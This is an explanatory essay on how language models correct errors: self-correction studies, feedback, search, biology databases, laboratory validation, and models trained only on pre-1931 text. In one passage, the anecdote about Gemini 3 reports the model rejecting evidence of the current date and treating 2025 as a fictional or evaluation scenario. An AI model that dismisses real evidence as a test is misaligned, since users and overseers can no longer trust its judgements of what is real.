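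A language model can run code to find out how a function behaves now, even if every copy of the manual online describes an old version. It can also run code to work out that 9 May 1931 was a Saturday. But a simulated oven returns only what its formulas imply, so it can't correct a false baking temperature that the model has written into them.

### Second attempts, with and without feedback

The easiest way to look for a mistake is to ask the model to check its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

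A simple calculation shows how a second attempt can do harm. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Its accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

If a model starts with 80 per cent of its answers right (p = 0.8), then fixes 30 per cent of the wrong ones (f = 0.3) and spoils 10 per cent of the right ones (s = 0.1), its accuracy falls to 78 per cent. It is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it has four times as many right answers to spoil. If someone tells the model which answers are wrong, it can leave the others alone, so s becomes 0 and accuracy rises to 86 per cent. Feedback can therefore help a lot without hinting at the correct answer.

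*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues in which models often failed to find errors that they could correct once someone pointed them out. In programming, an error message can show where the mistake is, but only if it comes from the current version of the program. A model that changes the code and then acts on an old message may try to fix a fault that is no longer there.

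Even good feedback doesn't always lead to a good correction. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compares three kinds of feedback on wrong answers. The simplest only tells the model that its answer is wrong. In the other two, either the model itself or a stronger model sees the right answer and any available worked solution, then explains the mistake without revealing the answer. Models still struggled to make full use of the feedback.

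Huang and colleagues' result no longer describes the best models, which often notice and fix mistakes while reasoning. Some researchers have trained models specifically to do this. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists two methods: SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach correction over several turns, and S²R, which rewards both the result and the steps. If those rewards depend on an answer key, the model received outside feedback in training, even if it gets none in use. Its ability to correct algebra unaided therefore doesn't show that it could have learned to do so without that feedback.

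Asking small models to reflect more still has limits. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that, past a certain point, longer self-corrections tended to be less accurate, both in models trained to reason and in ordinary chat models. Some of this may be because models write more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that length caused the mistakes.

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it reasons poorly or because it lacks information. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment to separate the two causes in small reasoning models. The researchers interrupt wrong solutions 20, 50, 80 or 90 per cent of the way through. They then add either a prompt to reflect, such as "Wait, is that correct?", or relevant information from a stronger model, without giving away the answer. If the prompt works, the model already had the information it needed. If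 only the added information works, more reflection probably wouldn't have helped.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, concludes that a model's own criticism can't identify information the model lacks. It also notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises.

### Search brings newer testimony

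The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the model would not accept that the year was 2025, even when he showed it articles and screenshots. It had no training text from that year, and Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. After he turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines he had given it and wrote "My internal clock was wrong", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

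This is one person's anecdote, but another user saw something similar. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* gives a writer's account of asking the model to edit their newsletter about recent events in AI. The model's written reasoning treated 2025 as the setting of a fictional scenario.

Gemini 3 had some reason to distrust Karpathy's articles, because a user can easily invent a headline or alter a screenshot. The search results were better evidence because a user has much less control over what a search engine finds on many publishers' websites.

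The model could have corrected part of its mistake without searching. People use a model only after its training text ends, so it should have expected the date to be later than anything it had read. It couldn't have worked out how much later, or what had happened since. A model can therefore infer that some of its beliefs are out of date, and can use search to find out which ones.

Search results are still testimony, so if every website about the bridge copies the plaque, finding 1932 on more of them doesn't make the date any more likely to be true. Before November 2012, a search for Sandy Island would have found maps that showed it. Later searches could find reports of open water at that location because a ship had gone there.

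A model can also make mistakes when it fetches information from a reliable source. In a case study described by Anthropic, researchers asked several AI agents to collect genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a virology database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a dependable collection. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers gave the agents gget virus, a tool that retrieves the data by a fixed procedure. The original errors came from how the agents used the database, so a model that reasoned better might not have needed the tool.

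### What databases and laboratories add

A DNA sequence looks like text, but a machine reads it from molecules and it isn't a person's description, so a database of sequences gives a model something close to direct experience. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that its agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in such data. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that features repeated stretches of DNA and that scientists adapted for editing genes.

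*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers had about 950 agents search a large DNA database. One agent spotted the repeats by eye (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports that a scientist in Copenhagen says the finding matched work his team had shared with Claude. If that work guided the search, the agents were relying partly on testimony.

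Anyone with the recorded sequences can check that they contain the repeats. The system's function was still unknown in early October, when Hunt (2026) described the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Similar known systems may suggest what it does, but somebody has to test that on the molecules.

Anthropic has also had Claude's predictions tested in the laboratory. Claude's task was to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* explains that two Claude models chose where to bind, ran existing design and folding programs, and screened the results. Outside companies then made and tested the proteins. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets.

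A target could count as a success even if some of its designs failed. Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that sells AI services, reports that 22 to 35 per cent of the designs worked, depending on the set-up. The Next Web gives 10 to 15 per cent as typical for the field, though success rates vary with the choice of targets. These figures suggest that Claude did well, but most of the designs that passed its screening still failed in the laboratory, and each failure showed the researchers something the folding programs had got wrong.

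A model can use such failures if it gets another attempt. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a study in which GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. A robotic laboratory tested the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40 per cent below the previous best. Testing so many mixtures would probably have produced some improvement even without good reasoning, so the 40 per cent doesn't measure GPT-5's contribution alone. But the papers it had read could not have shown GPT-5 which new mixtures would work.

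### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can test how far reasoning could replace new observations by training a model only on old documents and asking it about later discoveries. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 张 (2026) describes several attempts at such a test in *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* and reports that the models mostly failed.

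Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. He gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually only imitated the language of old physics. Hla also made the task a good deal easier because he knew which observations and thought experiments would turn out to matter, while a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles.

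Hla later trained a version to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails on such observations, according to its page, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. This is useful practice in noticing contradictions, but it makes any later success harder to interpret because the training has already taught the model that the old theory is wrong.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising it found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is

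surprise = −log₂ P(description) ÷ length in bytes

where P is the probability the model gives the description. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise with a model called TypewriterLM, trained on text up to 1913. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has read about modern events, showed no such rise.

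So these models inferred little about the later world from the earlier one. Some of their error in predicting later text may come from new names and words, though, and a model could predict a kind of event without predicting the words used to describe it.

The models are also weak reasoners by current standards. Luo and colleagues tested them on school science questions, most of which offer four answers, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

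| Model | Latest training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that scores no better than chance on school science was unlikely to discover relativity, whatever its documents contained. Some of the gap between models trained on old text and those trained on modern text comes from questions about things the former could not have read about. Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions from their own tests roughly halved talkie's disadvantage against a model of the same design trained on modern web pages. Scanning errors also contribute to the gap. For the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions.

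Later information can also enter the training text through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. An early version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger version's information included Germany's division after the Second World War. If such a model did produce relativity, researchers would first have to rule out that the theory came from later text in its training data.

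The most encouraging result for reasoning comes from programming. After seeing a few examples in Python, a language from the 1990s, talkie sometimes wrote a correct new program. One example encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. All its successes were single lines or small changes to the examples. They also involved working out the consequences of given rules, which requires much less than discovering the rules of nature.

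In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models cannot make that second kind of discovery. He accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive their consequences, but says it could not have come up with the assumptions, because too little experimental data existed for anyone to find them by generalising from examples. He proposes adding models of the physical world that learn from several senses.

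An experiment with simulated planets suggests that data alone would not be enough. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an orbital model many planetary systems that all followed Newton's law of gravity. Although the model had the observations it needed to find that law, 张 reports that it learned a different, wrong law for each system. These failures may not be permanent, since Mullainathan regards an AI system's refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 as a real conceptual advance.

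The best models of late 2026 might do much better on the Einstein test, but researchers can't use it on them because their training data includes relativity. Researchers would have to train a comparably capable model only on documents from before 1911, and there may not be enough of those documents.

### Measurements need interpreting

A successful Einstein test would show how much a reasoner can infer from old observations, but not that the resulting theory was true. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds. In 1915, using the finished theory of general relativity, he got 1.75. Both figures came from careful reasoning, before anyone had measured the effect.

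British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919 to measure how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. They used two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil and one on the island of Príncipe. The better Sobral telescope gave 1.98 arcseconds, the one on Príncipe gave 1.61, and the other Sobral telescope gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian prediction of 0.87. A reader who trusted all three equally would average them to 1.51, which matches neither that prediction nor Einstein's 1.75. The astronomers set the lowest figure aside because the images were blurred, probably by the Sun's heat on a mirror.

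Sociologist Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that computers fall short at this kind of judgement. BACON, a 1980s AI program, supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but people had already separated the data from the noise and given it data that fitted the laws. Collins thinks that separating data from noise requires belonging to a community of scientists, but his example doesn't support so strong a claim. A model could learn from the astronomers' notes that the images were blurred, or test the telescope if it had access to one.

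Reading the same data more carefully can't correct a fault in the instrument that produced it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude analysed raw files from a contract laboratory and put a compound's purity at 96.4 per cent. The laboratory's own figure was 96.33, according to eWeek. This shows that Claude interpreted the files correctly, but both figures came from the same measurements, so a badly calibrated instrument would have made both wrong.

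In 1979 astronomers used a modern machine to remeasure the blurred photographs from Sobral and got 1.55, with a margin of error that included Einstein's prediction of 1.75.
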